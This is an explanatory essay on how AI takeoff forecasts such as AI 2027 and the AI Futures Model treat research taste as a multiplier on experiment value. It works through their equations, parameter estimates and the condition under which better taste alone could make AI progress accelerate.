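# How AI takeoff forecasts model the growth of research taste, and whether it comes from experience

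## Research taste and its place in forecasts of AI takeoff

Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. Scientists have long used the phrase for the judgement that separates an experienced researcher from a novice. Forecasters of AI progress quantify it to predict what happens once AI systems do AI research themselves. In several of their models, taste is a number that multiplies the value of every experiment a company runs. How fast that number grows strongly affects how much AI progress speeds up.

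Takeoff is the period from the full automation of coding at an AI company to AI systems far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In episode *50* of the podcast AXRP (2026), Eli Lifland, a co-author of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, gave a median estimate of two years for its length and an 80th percentile of ten years or a bit more. Lifland expects that a very fast takeoff would come mostly from improvements in research taste.

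### One cycle of AI research

Most AI research is experimental. A researcher proposes an idea, such as a new way of filtering the text that a model learns from, and decides whether to test it ahead of other ideas. Someone then writes the code and runs the test on the company's chips, and the researcher interprets the result, which usually suggests the next idea. Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their work for *Automation of AI R&D* and found much the same cycle of creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results, with some time also spent on communication and studying other people's work.

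At a large company, many such cycles go on at once. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, describes a typical month. One big training run uses most of the company's computing power, and the research teams divide the rest. Each team does about one small training run a week and debugs its code on even smaller runs in between. Ideas that do well at small scale get a larger test, and those that pass eventually go into the big run. While one team writes code, the chips run another team's experiment, so little computing power is wasted.

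Kokotajlo and Lifland divide this work into experiment implementation and experiment selection. Implementation means coding, running and monitoring experiments, while selection means coming up with ideas, ranking them and working out what the results imply. In *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish the tasks of research engineers from those of research scientists, but note that the two jobs overlap. Owen also mentions that researchers may need to stay close to the details of implementation, which could hold automation back even where AI systems can write the code.

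Still, the division is useful, because implementation is proving easier to automate. All eight of Owen's interviewees expected automation over the following five years to center on tasks such as coding and debugging, with people still forming hypotheses and analyzing results. High-level planning took relatively little of their time but was crucial to a project's productivity. Kokotajlo and Lifland say coding is being automated first because examples of code are plentiful and it is easier to check whether a program works than whether an experiment was worth running. By the workshop in July 2025, Toner and colleagues saw AI systems providing the most value in engineering work, above all coding.

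### What the number measures

Suppose two teams have equally fast coders and each has enough computing power for twenty experiments a month. Two in twenty of the first team's experiments lead to a better model, compared with four in twenty of the second team's. If these successful experiments are all worth about the same, the second team has twice the research taste. The first team could keep up only by running forty experiments a month, which would take twice the computing power.

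Forecasters generalize the example by treating research effort as the product of two quantities. Experiment throughput (X) is the rate at which a company runs experiments, which depends on coding labor and on experiment compute, the computing power set aside for experiments. Research taste (T) is the value gained per experiment, scaled so that the company's median researcher scores 1. Lifland compares research effort to the number of "quality-adjusted experiments" a company can run. Doubling taste therefore raises research effort as much as doubling throughput does.

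*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) is a benchmark based on this exchange rate between taste and compute. A researcher who reaches an expert's score with half the experimental compute counts as having twice the expert's taste. To keep coding skill out of the measurement, the AI model being tested only designs experiments and draws conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, implements the experiments. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a measured taste of 2.3 times the expert baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). So AI systems already match or exceed human experts on at least part of what forecasters mean by taste, though TasteVal supplies the research problem and the wider definition includes choosing it.

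### Why forecasters single taste out

If AI systems could write any program instantly, the company would still have the same number of chips, all of them already busy. It could use them better by assigning most of them to its most promising project for a few days, looking for smaller versions of its experiments, and catching bugs before a run instead of after it. Kokotajlo and Lifland went through such gains one by one and guessed that coding a hundred times faster would make AI research about five times faster overall. In the AXRP interview, Lifland recalled that a newer model capped the speedup at roughly fifteen times, even with unlimited coding labor.

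Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. Toner and colleagues use the law to describe one possible course of automation. Once coding takes almost no time, the compute available for experiments limits the pace of research. More chips would relieve the shortage, but they take a long time to design and manufacture, so the remaining option is to get more out of each experiment. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore expect sharply diminishing returns from faster coding unless experiment selection improves too.

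Lifland grants that taste must also have a ceiling. The claim is only that this ceiling would limit progress later than the ceiling on coding, and for now that claim rests more on intuition than on measurement. Not every forecaster treats taste separately. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, uses a single automation process for both research taste and software engineering. That is reasonable for anyone who thinks that coding and taste lie on one continuum, from small tasks to large ones.

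Forecasters who do separate them use the following milestones:

- **Automated Coder (AC):** an AI system that can replace an AI company's whole coding staff. Its research taste may still be mediocre.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** an AI system that matches the best human AI researchers, in taste as well as coding, and makes them unnecessary for AI research.
- **Artificial superintelligence (ASI):** an AI system much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. For Lifland, "much better" means that its lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median one.

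Between AC and SAR, then, taste is the main thing an AI system still lacks. Takeoff is the whole stretch from AC to ASI.

### From research effort to better AI and back

Better research improves software, meaning the algorithms and data that turn computing power into a capable model. Software efficiency (S) is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields, relative to a base year. If today's methods need half as much compute as the base year's methods to train an equally capable model, S is 2. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by S, so a company that doubles S doubles its effective compute without buying more chips.

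Forecasters simplify by measuring AI capability on a single scale, effective compute. Two models at the same point on that scale can have different strengths, which matters a good deal for research taste.

Improvements in software also get harder to find, because researchers tend to make the easy ones first. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets this drag against the feedback loop in which better AI systems do better AI research, and treats the outcome as a contest between the two. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* expresses the drag with a standard equation from the economics of growth, which the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. With research effort written as taste times throughput, a simple version is:

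growth rate of S = c × (T × X) / S^β

Here c is a constant that fixes the units, and β is the difficulty exponent, which measures how quickly further gains get harder. (Epoch AI's version also has an exponent on research effort, so doubling the effort need not double the growth rate.) If β is 1, each doubling of S halves the growth rate that the same research effort produces, so the company must double its effort to maintain its growth rate. If β is 0.5, an increase of about 41% is enough.

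The loop closes when the company trains a new AI system with the better software and puts it to work on research. The new system has more effective compute behind it, and if it also has better taste, research effort goes up, S grows faster than it otherwise would, and the next system is better again. With throughput held fixed, whether the growth of S speeds up depends on how much taste improves each time S doubles. Each doubling takes less time than the last if the improvement more than makes up for the added difficulty, and more time if it falls short, even though AI systems are doing all the research.

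### Capability or experience

The equation does not include a reason for T to rise. An AI system's taste might improve because the system is more capable or because it has seen more experiments.

Lifland and colleagues take the first view in the AI Futures Model, the successor to the *AI 2027* forecasts. Their model treats taste as a function of effective compute, an assumption that can be called capability-driven taste. Choosing experiments is then a skill like any other, which improves as the AI system becomes more capable in general, regardless of how many experiments it has learned from. This assumption has some merit. Kokotajlo and Lifland had already raised the possibility that top-level research skill is similar enough to top-level coding skill for AI systems to generalize from coding to research.

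The opposing view is that taste comes from experience, meaning the experiments whose results a researcher, human or AI, has observed and learned from. *Research is exploration*, a comment in the online discussion of the AI Futures Model, argues that taste is a feel for which experiments will be informative, and that this feel comes from looking at the world. The experience can be secondhand, from textbooks or conversations with experts, but someone has to have run the experiments. On this account, taste is a stock that grows with experience and loses value as research moves into unfamiliar territory.

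Suppose a company with a fixed supply of chips and fully automated coding has just trained an AI system with twice the effective compute of its predecessor. If taste is capability-driven, the new system chooses better experiments from its first day, and the company can work toward the next improvement faster. If taste is experience-driven, the system has to learn from experimental results first, and the chips limit how many results come in each month. The compute shortage that better taste was supposed to offset would then also slow the growth of taste, so takeoff could be much slower.

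Both assumptions could be partly true. A more capable AI system may well have higher sample efficiency, meaning that it learns more from each experiment it observes. Capability and experience would then both contribute to research taste, and the forecast would depend on how far better learning can make up for a limited supply of results.

It is hard to tell from past progress whether research taste comes from general capability or from experience, because successive AI models have had both more effective compute and more published research to learn from. In TasteVal, Sherburn tested every model under the same limits on compute and time, so a larger budget for experiments during the test cannot explain why newer models scored higher. They may have been more capable, and they may also have learned, in training, from more of the experiments that other people had run.

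## AI 2027: research taste as a step between capability milestones

In their April 2025 takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland define a series of milestones, each requiring more research taste than the one before, and estimate how long an AI company would take to get from each to the next. They don't use an equation for the growth of research taste.

The first milestone is a superhuman coder (SC), which the forecast assumes will exist in March 2027. This is a stricter milestone than the Automated Coder. An SC has to run thirty times as many agents as the company has human researchers, using 5% of the company's computing power, and each agent has to finish coding tasks thirty times faster than the company's best coder. Its research taste can still be poor. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain has an AI system in January 2027 that is nearly as good as the top human experts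 at research engineering, but only as good as OpenBrain's 25th-percentile scientist at deciding what to study and which experiments to run.

The next milestone is the SAR, which here must also meet the thirtyfold requirements for speed and number of copies. Between SAR and ASI, Kokotajlo and Lifland place a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), whose lead over the best human researcher is twice that person's lead over the company's median researcher. They count these leads in doublings, so if the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's (two doublings), a SIAR's work is worth sixteen times the best researcher's (four doublings).

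### Human years divided by a speedup

For each gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how many years OpenBrain's human staff would need to reach the next milestone if the company banned its new AI systems from doing research and added no staff or chips. They also give each milestone a progress multiplier, which is how many weeks of AI-free progress on algorithms the company makes in one week with the AI system's help. Dividing the human-only years by the multiplier gives the calendar time. In Lifland's rough example in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a gap of three human-only years with a multiplier of 5 takes three-fifths of a year.

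People would need a median of 19 years to get from SAR to SIAR. If the multiplier stayed at the SAR's 25, the gap would take about nine months. In the simulation, the multiplier climbs toward 250 as the AI systems approach SIAR, which shortens the estimate to under four months.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only years to the next milestone (median, 80% interval) | Simulated years to the next milestone (median) | Median date |
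|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC | 5 | 15% chance of 0, otherwise 4 (1.5 to 10) | 0.3 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| SAR | 25 | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 0.3 | July 2027 |
| SIAR | 250 | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 0.16 | November 2027 |
| ASI | 2,000 | | | April 2028 |

The 80% interval for the arrival of ASI runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch. Three of them estimated the gap from SAR to SIAR at 11.5 human-only years, well below 19. They still expected it to take a full calendar year, so they evidently assumed a much smaller speedup.

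Lifland now considers the human-only years the biggest weakness of the method, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. Some of the estimates came from Kokotajlo's ideas about what the next milestone would require, which Lifland extrapolated to the later gaps.

### Why a superhuman coder might lack taste

Kokotajlo and Lifland considered several reasons why an AI system might code superbly but choose experiments badly, which would leave a gap between the superhuman coder (SC) and superhuman AI researcher (SAR) milestones. They put a 15% probability on there being no gap, because people are bad at predicting which skills will be hard to automate and because skill at coding may transfer to research.

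AI 2027 puts 55% on a lack of suitable training environments, the scored tasks on which an AI system practices. OpenBrain would then have to build new ones. An AI system might have to predict an experiment's result before it runs, or name the research directions that turned out best over the past six months without knowing anything about that period. Many research tasks are hard to score because they have no clear right answer. If the new environments need no more computing power than the old ones (25%), people could build them and train an SAR in about two years. If they need much more (30%), it would take about five years, and the training might consist of teams of AI agents carrying out large machine-learning projects, each lasting years from the agents' point of view.

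The remaining 30% covers a scientific problem that more engineering would not solve. Research requires an AI system to learn from little data, which coding may not, and this ability may depend on the system's basic design. Kokotajlo and Lifland again guessed that solving the problem would take about five years. They pointed out that game-playing AI went from AlphaGo to the much more data-efficient EfficientZero in about a decade.

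AI 2027 does allow for taste that comes from experience. An AI system that practices on large research projects learns from experiments, which use up chips. The scientific problem is also largely one of sample efficiency. But AI 2027 treats these only as reasons why reaching SAR would take longer. It doesn't return to how an AI system acquires still better taste after reaching SAR.

Experience matters more in the AI 2027 scenario. In March 2027 OpenBrain has a superhuman coder but finds research taste hard to train, because feedback on research is slow and data are scarce. It gives about a thousand copies of the coder a few hundred chips and a set of research challenges, and scores them on how impressive their progress is. In June the best human researchers still contribute some taste, and research would slow by half without the human staff. But when these researchers propose an idea, the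 AI systems often reply with a report showing that they tested it three weeks earlier and found it unpromising. By September a new system is better at AI research than any human.

### Eight answers about the best researchers

The multipliers of 250 and 2,000 require AI systems to choose experiments far better than any person can. To judge how much better is possible, Kokotajlo and Lifland looked at how much people differ. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they surveyed eight friends who were current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best people rather than its median, though they give the question only in paraphrase.

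The median answer was 6.25 times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 before they saw the replies. The median for experiment selection alone, excluding engineering, was 3.25. This is an estimate of the taste spread, the ratio of a top researcher's taste to that of a median researcher at the same company.

These are eight opinions about hypothetical companies, from people who knew the forecasters and may have shared their outlook. Kokotajlo and Lifland add that AI companies pay their top researchers far more than the rest, which is consistent with a large spread but does not measure it. Later surveys and tests have added to the evidence. A spread of 3.25 also does not show whether the best researchers are better because they have more talent or because they have watched more experiments succeed and fail.

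A SIAR is two median-to-best jumps above the SAR. Each jump is a factor of 3.25, and 3.25 squared is a little over 10, so Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied the SAR's multiplier of 25 by 10 to get 250 for the SIAR. They multiplied by another 8 to get 2,000 for ASI, having lowered that factor because they expected further gains to get harder.

The SAR's multiplier of 25 also draws on the survey, though less directly. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that researchers working thirty times faster on the same chips would speed up progress about 7 times. Having thirty times as many researchers would multiply that by 3, and making them all as good as the best would multiply it by another 2.5, the square root of 6.25. They took the square root because a real company already employs some of its best people. They then cut the product by about half, since copies of one AI system would share the same blind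 spots, and got 26. A separate adjustment of someone else's survey gave 24. When they instead listed every source of speedup, including several for better taste, and multiplied them together, they got 417, which felt too high to them.

### Room above the human range

Squaring the taste spread makes sense only if taste can go that far beyond the best humans. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that it can go much further. They say an AI system at the limits of intelligence could be at least 1,000 times better than the top humans through experiment selection alone. They argue that the differences between researchers do not seem to shrink toward the top of the human range, and that nothing suggests humans are close to the limits of intelligence.

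Kokotajlo and Lifland also offer a thought experiment: if there were a thousand or a million Earths, one of them would probably have a researcher with about ten times the taste of anyone alive today. AI systems could have even better taste, since they need not resemble human brains. Kokotajlo and Lifland call this highly speculative, but the forecast needs only a small part of this potential improvement. The multiplier rises 80-fold from SAR to ASI, so even a ceiling of 100 would leave the dates almost unchanged, provided that taste did not become much harder to improve before then.

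Steve Newman's *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* questioned the large multipliers, arguing that any activity AI could not speed up would hold back all the others. Newman withdrew that objection in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* after learning that an SAR must by definition outdo people at every part of AI research. But Newman was still unsure whether AI systems could get so much more out of a roughly fixed supply of chips and data, and asked for evidence that superhuman taste would let them do so.

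The replies contained no such evidence. One commenter guessed that the median employee of an AI company is ten times worse at using compute than the best, which would make a SIAR a hundred times better than the best. The commenter called this aggressive but reasonable. Kokotajlo and Lifland apply the same rule to a 3.25-fold gap between the median and the best, and conclude that a SIAR would be ten times better than the best. The rule is of little use for predicting the abilities of superhuman researchers when two informed guesses about human ones lead to answers ten times apart.

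### Diminishing returns and the parameter r

The 19 human-only years between SAR and SIAR come from a rule about diminishing returns. Each time the total human labor spent on improving AI algorithms doubles, the value of an AI system's research labor doubles r times. If r is 1, doubling the total human labor doubles that value. A staff of fixed size takes longer to complete each doubling, because it must add as much labor as has been spent so far.

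Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated r from an example. They counted the work needed to automate OpenBrain's median researcher as about 10 years of research at the 2025 rate, and guessed that people would need 5 more years to get from there to SAR. Total labor would then grow from 10 to 15, or about 0.6 doublings. Over the same stretch, the AI system goes from the level of the median researcher to that of the best, a gain they put at about fivefold on the basis of their survey. That is 2.3 doublings, so:

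r = log₂(5) / log₂(15/10) ≈ 2.3 / 0.6 ≈ 4

SIAR is twice as many doublings above SAR as SAR is above the median researcher, so it takes twice as many doublings of labor. Labor grew by a factor of 1.5 the first time and must now grow by 1.5 twice over:

human-only years from SAR to SIAR = 15 × (15/10)² − 15 ≈ 19

Neither r nor the fivefold gain appears in this second formula. The 19-year figure depends only on the definition of SIAR, the 10 years of past work and the guess that people would need 5 more years to get from the median researcher to SAR. It is very sensitive to that guess. If people needed 10 more years, r would be about 2.3 and the next gap would take 60 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for the guess, from 1 year to 25, accounts for nearly all of the range from 2.3 to 380 years.

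The time from SAR to SIAR in this forecast depends less on how far taste varies among people than on how much work it takes to raise an AI system's taste, which Kokotajlo and Lifland had no data on. Raising the estimate of that work from 19 human-only years to 60 lengthens the time from under four months to about eleven. Cutting the taste spread from 3.25 to 2, which lowers the SIAR's multiplier from 250 to 100, adds only about six weeks, because the company spends most of the period near the lower end of the multiplier's range.

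Once AI systems do all the research, r itself affects whether progress accelerates. If the rate of progress is proportional to the value of their labor, each doubling of that value takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. With r at 4, that is about 60% as long, so progress accelerates rapidly. With r at 1, every doubling takes the same time, and with r below 1, each takes longer than the last.

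Tom Davidson, whose 2023 report on takeoff speeds uses a very similar rule, put r at 2 in 2022 and later lowered the estimate to 1.2, which would make each doubling take 89% as long as the last. Davidson mainly measures how much less compute newer algorithms need to match an older AI system, then doubles the result to allow for new abilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this allowance is too small, since older algorithms may be unable to reach some abilities with any amount of compute. As a comparison, they say the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years and still lose to the best chess programs. Their objection to Davidson's method is fair and supports a higher r, but it doesn't show that r is 4.

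### Labor without experiments

In this rule, taste improves with accumulated labor. It has no term for how many experiments the AI researchers have observed or what they learned from them. The omission is harmless as long as people do the work. In the human-only thought experiment, the staff and the chips are both fixed, so each year adds one year of labor and one year of experiments. The rule would fit equally well whether the labor or the experiments made the AI systems better.

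Once AI systems do the research, labor can grow faster than the number of experiments. OpenBrain can run hundreds of thousands of AI researchers at many times human speed, but it has the same chips as before. AI 2027 forecasts that the company will make 19 years' worth of human progress in under four months as it goes from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to a superintelligent one (SIAR). Part of that speedup comes from smaller and less wasteful experiments. The last tenfold gain comes from better research taste, without adding experiments.

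Suppose an AI system could reach a SIAR's taste only by learning from as many results as the human staff would have produced in 19 years. The chips could not produce that many in four months, so OpenBrain would have to wait, or its AI systems would have to learn far more from each result than people do. Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed for scarce compute when they set the multipliers, by asking researchers how much a tenfold cut in compute would slow them down. But that question covers only how much researchers get done with the taste they already have, not how quickly their taste would improve if they saw fewer results.

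In the exchange with Newman, Lifland called taste "the key skill" in AI research and said it was relatively independent of the domain, while agreeing that expertise helps. Lifland also expected AI systems with superhuman data efficiency to learn very quickly whatever a new field required. If so, abundant labor could make up for a shortage of results, and dividing by the multiplier would be roughly right. The forecast depends on something like this but includes no argument for it.

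On December 31, 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a notice to the AI 2027 forecast referring readers to its replacement, the AI Futures Model, in which research taste improves as AI systems become more capable. The rate of that improvement affects whether the model predicts a very fast takeoff more than any other parameter does. In the AXRP interview, Lifland said that essentially nobody had studied this rate, at least in public.

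## The AI Futures Model: research taste as a function of effective compute

In the AI Futures Model of December 2025, Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues replaced AI 2027's estimates of how long progress would take with only human researchers with a set of equations. The forecaster chooses how fast research taste rises with effective compute. Thomas Kwa, who built METR's simpler model from this one, counts 33 parameters in it and says about six of them, which the simpler model omits, are needed to model taste. Because Kwa's model doesn't represent taste separately, its software progress cannot grow faster than exponentially unless labor or compute does, so Kwa does not try to predict whether better taste alone could make progress accelerate.

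### One bell curve for people and AI systems

Lifland and colleagues assume that human research taste has a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of taste follows a bell curve. Each additional standard deviation therefore multiplies taste by the same factor. In the December 2025 version, the researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations above the median, has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste, so the factor is 3.7^(1/3.1), or about 1.53. A researcher two standard deviations above the median gets 2.3 times as much out of each experiment as the median researcher.

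An AI system has a place on the same curve. Its distance above the human median, z, is a number of standard deviations that rises with the logarithm of effective compute, E:

z = z_AC + s × log(E / E_AC)

Here E_AC is the effective compute at which an AI system becomes an Automated Coder (AC), z_AC is the taste of that system, and s is the taste slope. Because of the logarithm, every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of standard deviations, whether it comes early or late. A second equation turns standard deviations back into value per experiment:

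T_AI = 3.7^(z / 3.1)

The AI system matches the median researcher at z = 0 and the 99.9th-percentile researcher at z = 3.1. The model also caps taste, but the cap matters only far above the human range.

The forecaster has to supply the starting level and the slope. With Kokotajlo's settings from December 2025, AI systems reach the taste of a median researcher at about the time they make coding ten times faster. Kokotajlo checked this afterwards and thought it sounded about right.

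An exponential of a logarithm is a power law, so the two equations reduce to one:

T_AI ∝ E^m

The exponent m is the taste elasticity, the number of doublings of taste per doubling of effective compute. It depends on both the slope and the taste spread. An AI system could climb the human bell curve quickly and still gain little taste if the best researchers were hardly better than the median one. Lifland and colleagues' median value for m is 0.248. Each doubling of effective compute then improves taste by about 19%, and doubling taste takes roughly a sixteenfold increase in compute.

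### The unit of the taste slope

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the August 2026 revision of the model, raised Lifland's median for the slope from 2.1 standard deviations to 2.3. It is unclear how large an increase in effective compute the 2.1 figure corresponds to. If AI systems gained 2.1 standard deviations with every doubling, m would be about 1.3, and if they gained that much with every tenfold increase, it would be about 0.39, neither of which is close to 0.248.

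The value of m suggests that the slope is the number of standard deviations AI systems gain per year of progress at the recent rate. On a bell curve with a spread of 3.7, a gain of 2.1 standard deviations multiplies taste by 2.4. With m at 0.248, taste grows that much when effective compute grows about 36-fold. Lifland has put GPT-5 at about 10,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4, and OpenAI released the two models 29 months apart. At that pace, a 36-fold increase takes eleven months, or roughly a year.

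That is an inference from the arithmetic, but the unit matters. The published m is too low for progress to accelerate through better taste alone, while reading 2.1 as standard deviations per tenfold increase would give an m that is high enough.

A "year of progress" is an amount of effective compute, not a length of time. If AI research sped up tenfold, the company would make a year of progress in about five weeks, and its AI systems would still gain 2.1 standard deviations in research taste.

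All of this relies on a single scale of capability. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that the idea of training compute as one number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". The model now displays capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. But the model defines the index as a rescaled logarithm of effective compute, so a straight line on one scale is still straight on the other.

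### From one AI system to a whole company

A company employs many researchers of differing taste, and the model needs one number for all of them. Lifland and colleagues have the AI systems replace every researcher whose taste they exceed, then take the mean over the resulting staff. With a spread of 3.7, the mean changes as follows:

| AI system's place among the company's researchers | AI system's taste | Company's taste |
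|---|---|---|
| No AI system | | 1.09 |
| 25th percentile | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| Median | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| 84th percentile (1 standard deviation up) | 1.53 | 1.59 |
| 98th percentile (2 up) | 2.33 | 2.34 |
| 99.9th percentile (3.1 up) | 3.70 | 3.70 |

The company's research taste starts slightly above 1 because a few very good researchers pull the mean above the median. An AI system as good as the median researcher raises it by only about 12%, since it replaces just the weaker half of the staff. Improving the AI system from there to the 99.9th percentile triples the company's taste. Past that point, people contribute almost nothing to the mean, so the company's taste is essentially the AI system's.

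In a discussion with the model's authors, Kwa doubted that a plain average of the staff's taste was right, because the top 0.3% of researchers can set directions for everyone else and so probably add more than their 0.3% share. One author agreed that the mean was a simplification and said the team had planned to try another method but did not get to it in time. The author added that a faithful method would be complicated, because the model would have to track how much experiment compute each person and AI system controls. The model also does not allow for human and AI taste that complement each other.

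The objection is a good one, but it affects only the forecast up to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). In the extreme case, the best researchers already choose every experiment and the company's taste is 3.7 from the start. AI systems would then add nothing to taste until they overtook those researchers. The 3.4-fold improvement that the mean gives between the all-human company and SAR would disappear, making this stretch of takeoff slower. After SAR, people drop out of the average however it is computed, and taste grows with effective compute at the same m as before.

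### Taste, throughput and software

The rest of the loop is the one already described for AI research in general, with research effort (T × X) raising software efficiency:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × T × X

This is the earlier equation for the growth rate of S, multiplied through by S and with the constant left out.

Throughput combines experiment compute (C) with coding labor (L), in a form that economists call a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function:

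X = [α × (C^0.65)^ρ + (1 − α) × (L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight α sets the relative importance of compute. The exponents 0.65 and 0.5 are the default values for diminishing returns. With an exponent of 0.5, a company has to quadruple its coding labor to double that labor's contribution. The parameter ρ determines how well one input can substitute for the other. Its median is about −0.155, which makes compute and labor slight complements. In METR's note, Kwa recounts asking Lifland why the model did not use the simpler Cobb–Douglas form, in which ρ is 0 and the two inputs multiply. Lifland answered that unlimited compute would then produce unlimited progress even with fixed labor, which seemed implausible.

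A negative ρ also limits how much coding labor can raise X. As coding labor grows without bound, the second term in the brackets shrinks to zero, and X levels off at a value that depends only on experiment compute.

Doubling taste always doubles research effort in these equations, because taste has no exponent of its own. Experiment compute has diminishing returns, so even with unlimited coding labor, a company would need 2.9 times as much of it to double research effort. This complicates comparisons with Sherburn's TasteVal, where a researcher who needs half the compute counts as having twice the taste. If the model's diminishing returns applied to that benchmark, the same researcher would have only about 1.6 times the taste.

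Kwa questioned whether the throughput equation would still hold with enormous amounts of labor. The authors based its parameters on what human researchers could do with ten times the compute or with unlimited coders. A superhuman AI researcher might find ways to run each experiment on less compute, or coordinate so well that the returns to extra labor diminish more slowly. One of the authors agreed that the penalties for adding labor should ideally differ between people and AI systems. Kwa was unsure whether these gains differed from giving the AI system more taste. In the equations they often would not, because only the product of taste and throughput matters.

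### The condition for a taste-only singularity

Lifland and colleagues expect that in the fastest takeoffs, each doubling of AI capabilities takes less time than the last. This usually happens through a taste-only singularity, in which better research taste shortens the doublings without any added chips or coding labor.

The condition for it follows from the equations. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, and hold training compute and throughput fixed. Effective compute then grows only through software, so each doubling of S multiplies taste by 2^m. Taste is proportional to S^m, and the growth rate of software efficiency becomes:

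growth rate of S ∝ S^m / S^β = S^(m − β)

If m exceeds β, the growth rate rises as software improves, because taste improves faster than the remaining problems get harder. If m is less than β, the growth rate falls.

The authors describe the strength of the effect by comparing successive doublings of research speed, which here means doublings of taste. Taste doubles when S has grown by a factor of 2^(1/m). Over that stretch the growth rate changes by a factor of:

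(2^(1/m))^(m − β) = 2^(1 − β/m)

The next doubling of taste needs S to grow by the same factor again, starting from this new growth rate. The ratio of its length to the length of the previous doubling is therefore:

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

A taste-only singularity occurs when b is below 1. With the published medians, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248, so b is 2^0.27, or about 1.2. Each doubling of research speed therefore takes about 20% longer than the last.

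Doubling taste at this m requires about four doublings of software efficiency, which make further progress 2.4 times harder. The AI systems doing the research become only twice as good at it, so the growth rate falls by about a sixth with each doubling of taste. If the first doubling of research speed took six months, the fifth would take just over a year. The slowdown is mild, since research would already be sixteen times as fast as at the start when the fifth doubling began.

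The formula has the same form as AI 2027's, with m/β in place of r. At the median, m/β is 0.79. Lifland and colleagues put the ratio of successive doublings in AI 2027 at roughly 0.7 (the simulation used lower values of r than the 4 in the example above). They attribute most of the change to assuming that taste improves more slowly. The estimate of the taste spread has risen slightly since AI 2027, from 3.25 to 3.7. They consider their value of β fairly aggressive.

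In the median case, m would equal β if the slope were about 2.7 instead of 2.1, or if the taste spread were 5.3 instead of 3.7. Both changes are small relative to the uncertainty in those numbers, and the condition for an explosion driven by taste alone held in 38% of the December 2025 simulations with Lifland's parameters. The median result therefore doesn't rule out such an explosion.

Takeoff does not have to be slow if the condition fails, because the taste-only case holds the number of chips fixed, whereas the full model lets compute grow. Doubling both training and experiment compute raises research effort by up to 1.9 times, even before software improves. Part of this increase comes from the larger training run, since a bigger AI system has better taste in this model.

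At the other extreme, b can never fall below 0.5, however steep the slope. If it stayed at 0.5 and the first doubling took six months, the second would take three months, the third six weeks, and infinitely many doublings would take a year in total. This is the reason for the term "singularity", although no real process could follow the equations that far.

Training time slows the growth of research taste, because a new algorithm can't improve an AI's taste until the company has trained a system with it. The original model ignored this delay. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* adds an explicit simulation of the leading company's training run, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

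### Taste far above the human range

The other obstacle is an upper limit on research taste, which Lifland and colleagues assume exists, as it does for intelligence in general. As an AI system approaches the limit, each doubling of effective compute improves its taste by less than the constant m would imply. When the effective value of m drops below β, better taste can no longer speed up progress by itself. Every taste-only singularity in the model therefore ends, though AI may pass superintelligence first. The formula for b leaves out this limit, and Lifland and colleagues say that the limits usually slow the path to superintelligence only somewhat.

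Taste therefore keeps growing almost exponentially with each standard deviation over a long range between the best humans and the ceiling. Kwa questioned this assumption too. Three standard deviations multiply taste by about 3.7, so nine should multiply it by 3.7 cubed, or about 50. Kwa had "no idea" whether a researcher that far above the median would have ideas fifty times better.

The model places a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) 9.3 standard deviations above the median in research taste. The best human is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, and a SIAR's lead over the best human is twice that. On a bell curve, fewer than one person in a billion billion would be as far above the median as a SIAR. At the median value of m, an AI system would need about 40,000 times more effective compute to go from the level of the best human to that of a SIAR.

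One of the authors replied that the ceiling makes growth slower than exponential in practice, but that an exponential approximates the model well around the human range. The author also pointed to a survey with twelve responses. If the exponential is right for people, one standard deviation should multiply research taste by the same factor near the top of the range as it does on average between the median and the top. The responses implied that the ratio of these two factors was 1.01 for a population of 1,000 researchers, or 0.95 for a population of 100, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The author advised taking this with "a huge grain of salt".

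Even taken at face value, the survey supports the curve only up to 3.1 standard deviations, and the forecast depends on it holding for another six. The reply about the ceiling does little to help, because a ceiling that barely changes the path to superintelligence is too high to correct the curve at nine standard deviations. Someone who thinks better choices stop adding value sooner should assume a lower ceiling, which would shorten or prevent a taste-only singularity even if m exceeded β within the human range.

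### Where experiments enter

Experiments enter the model only as throughput. Running more of them improves taste only by raising software efficiency, which raises effective compute, on which taste depends.

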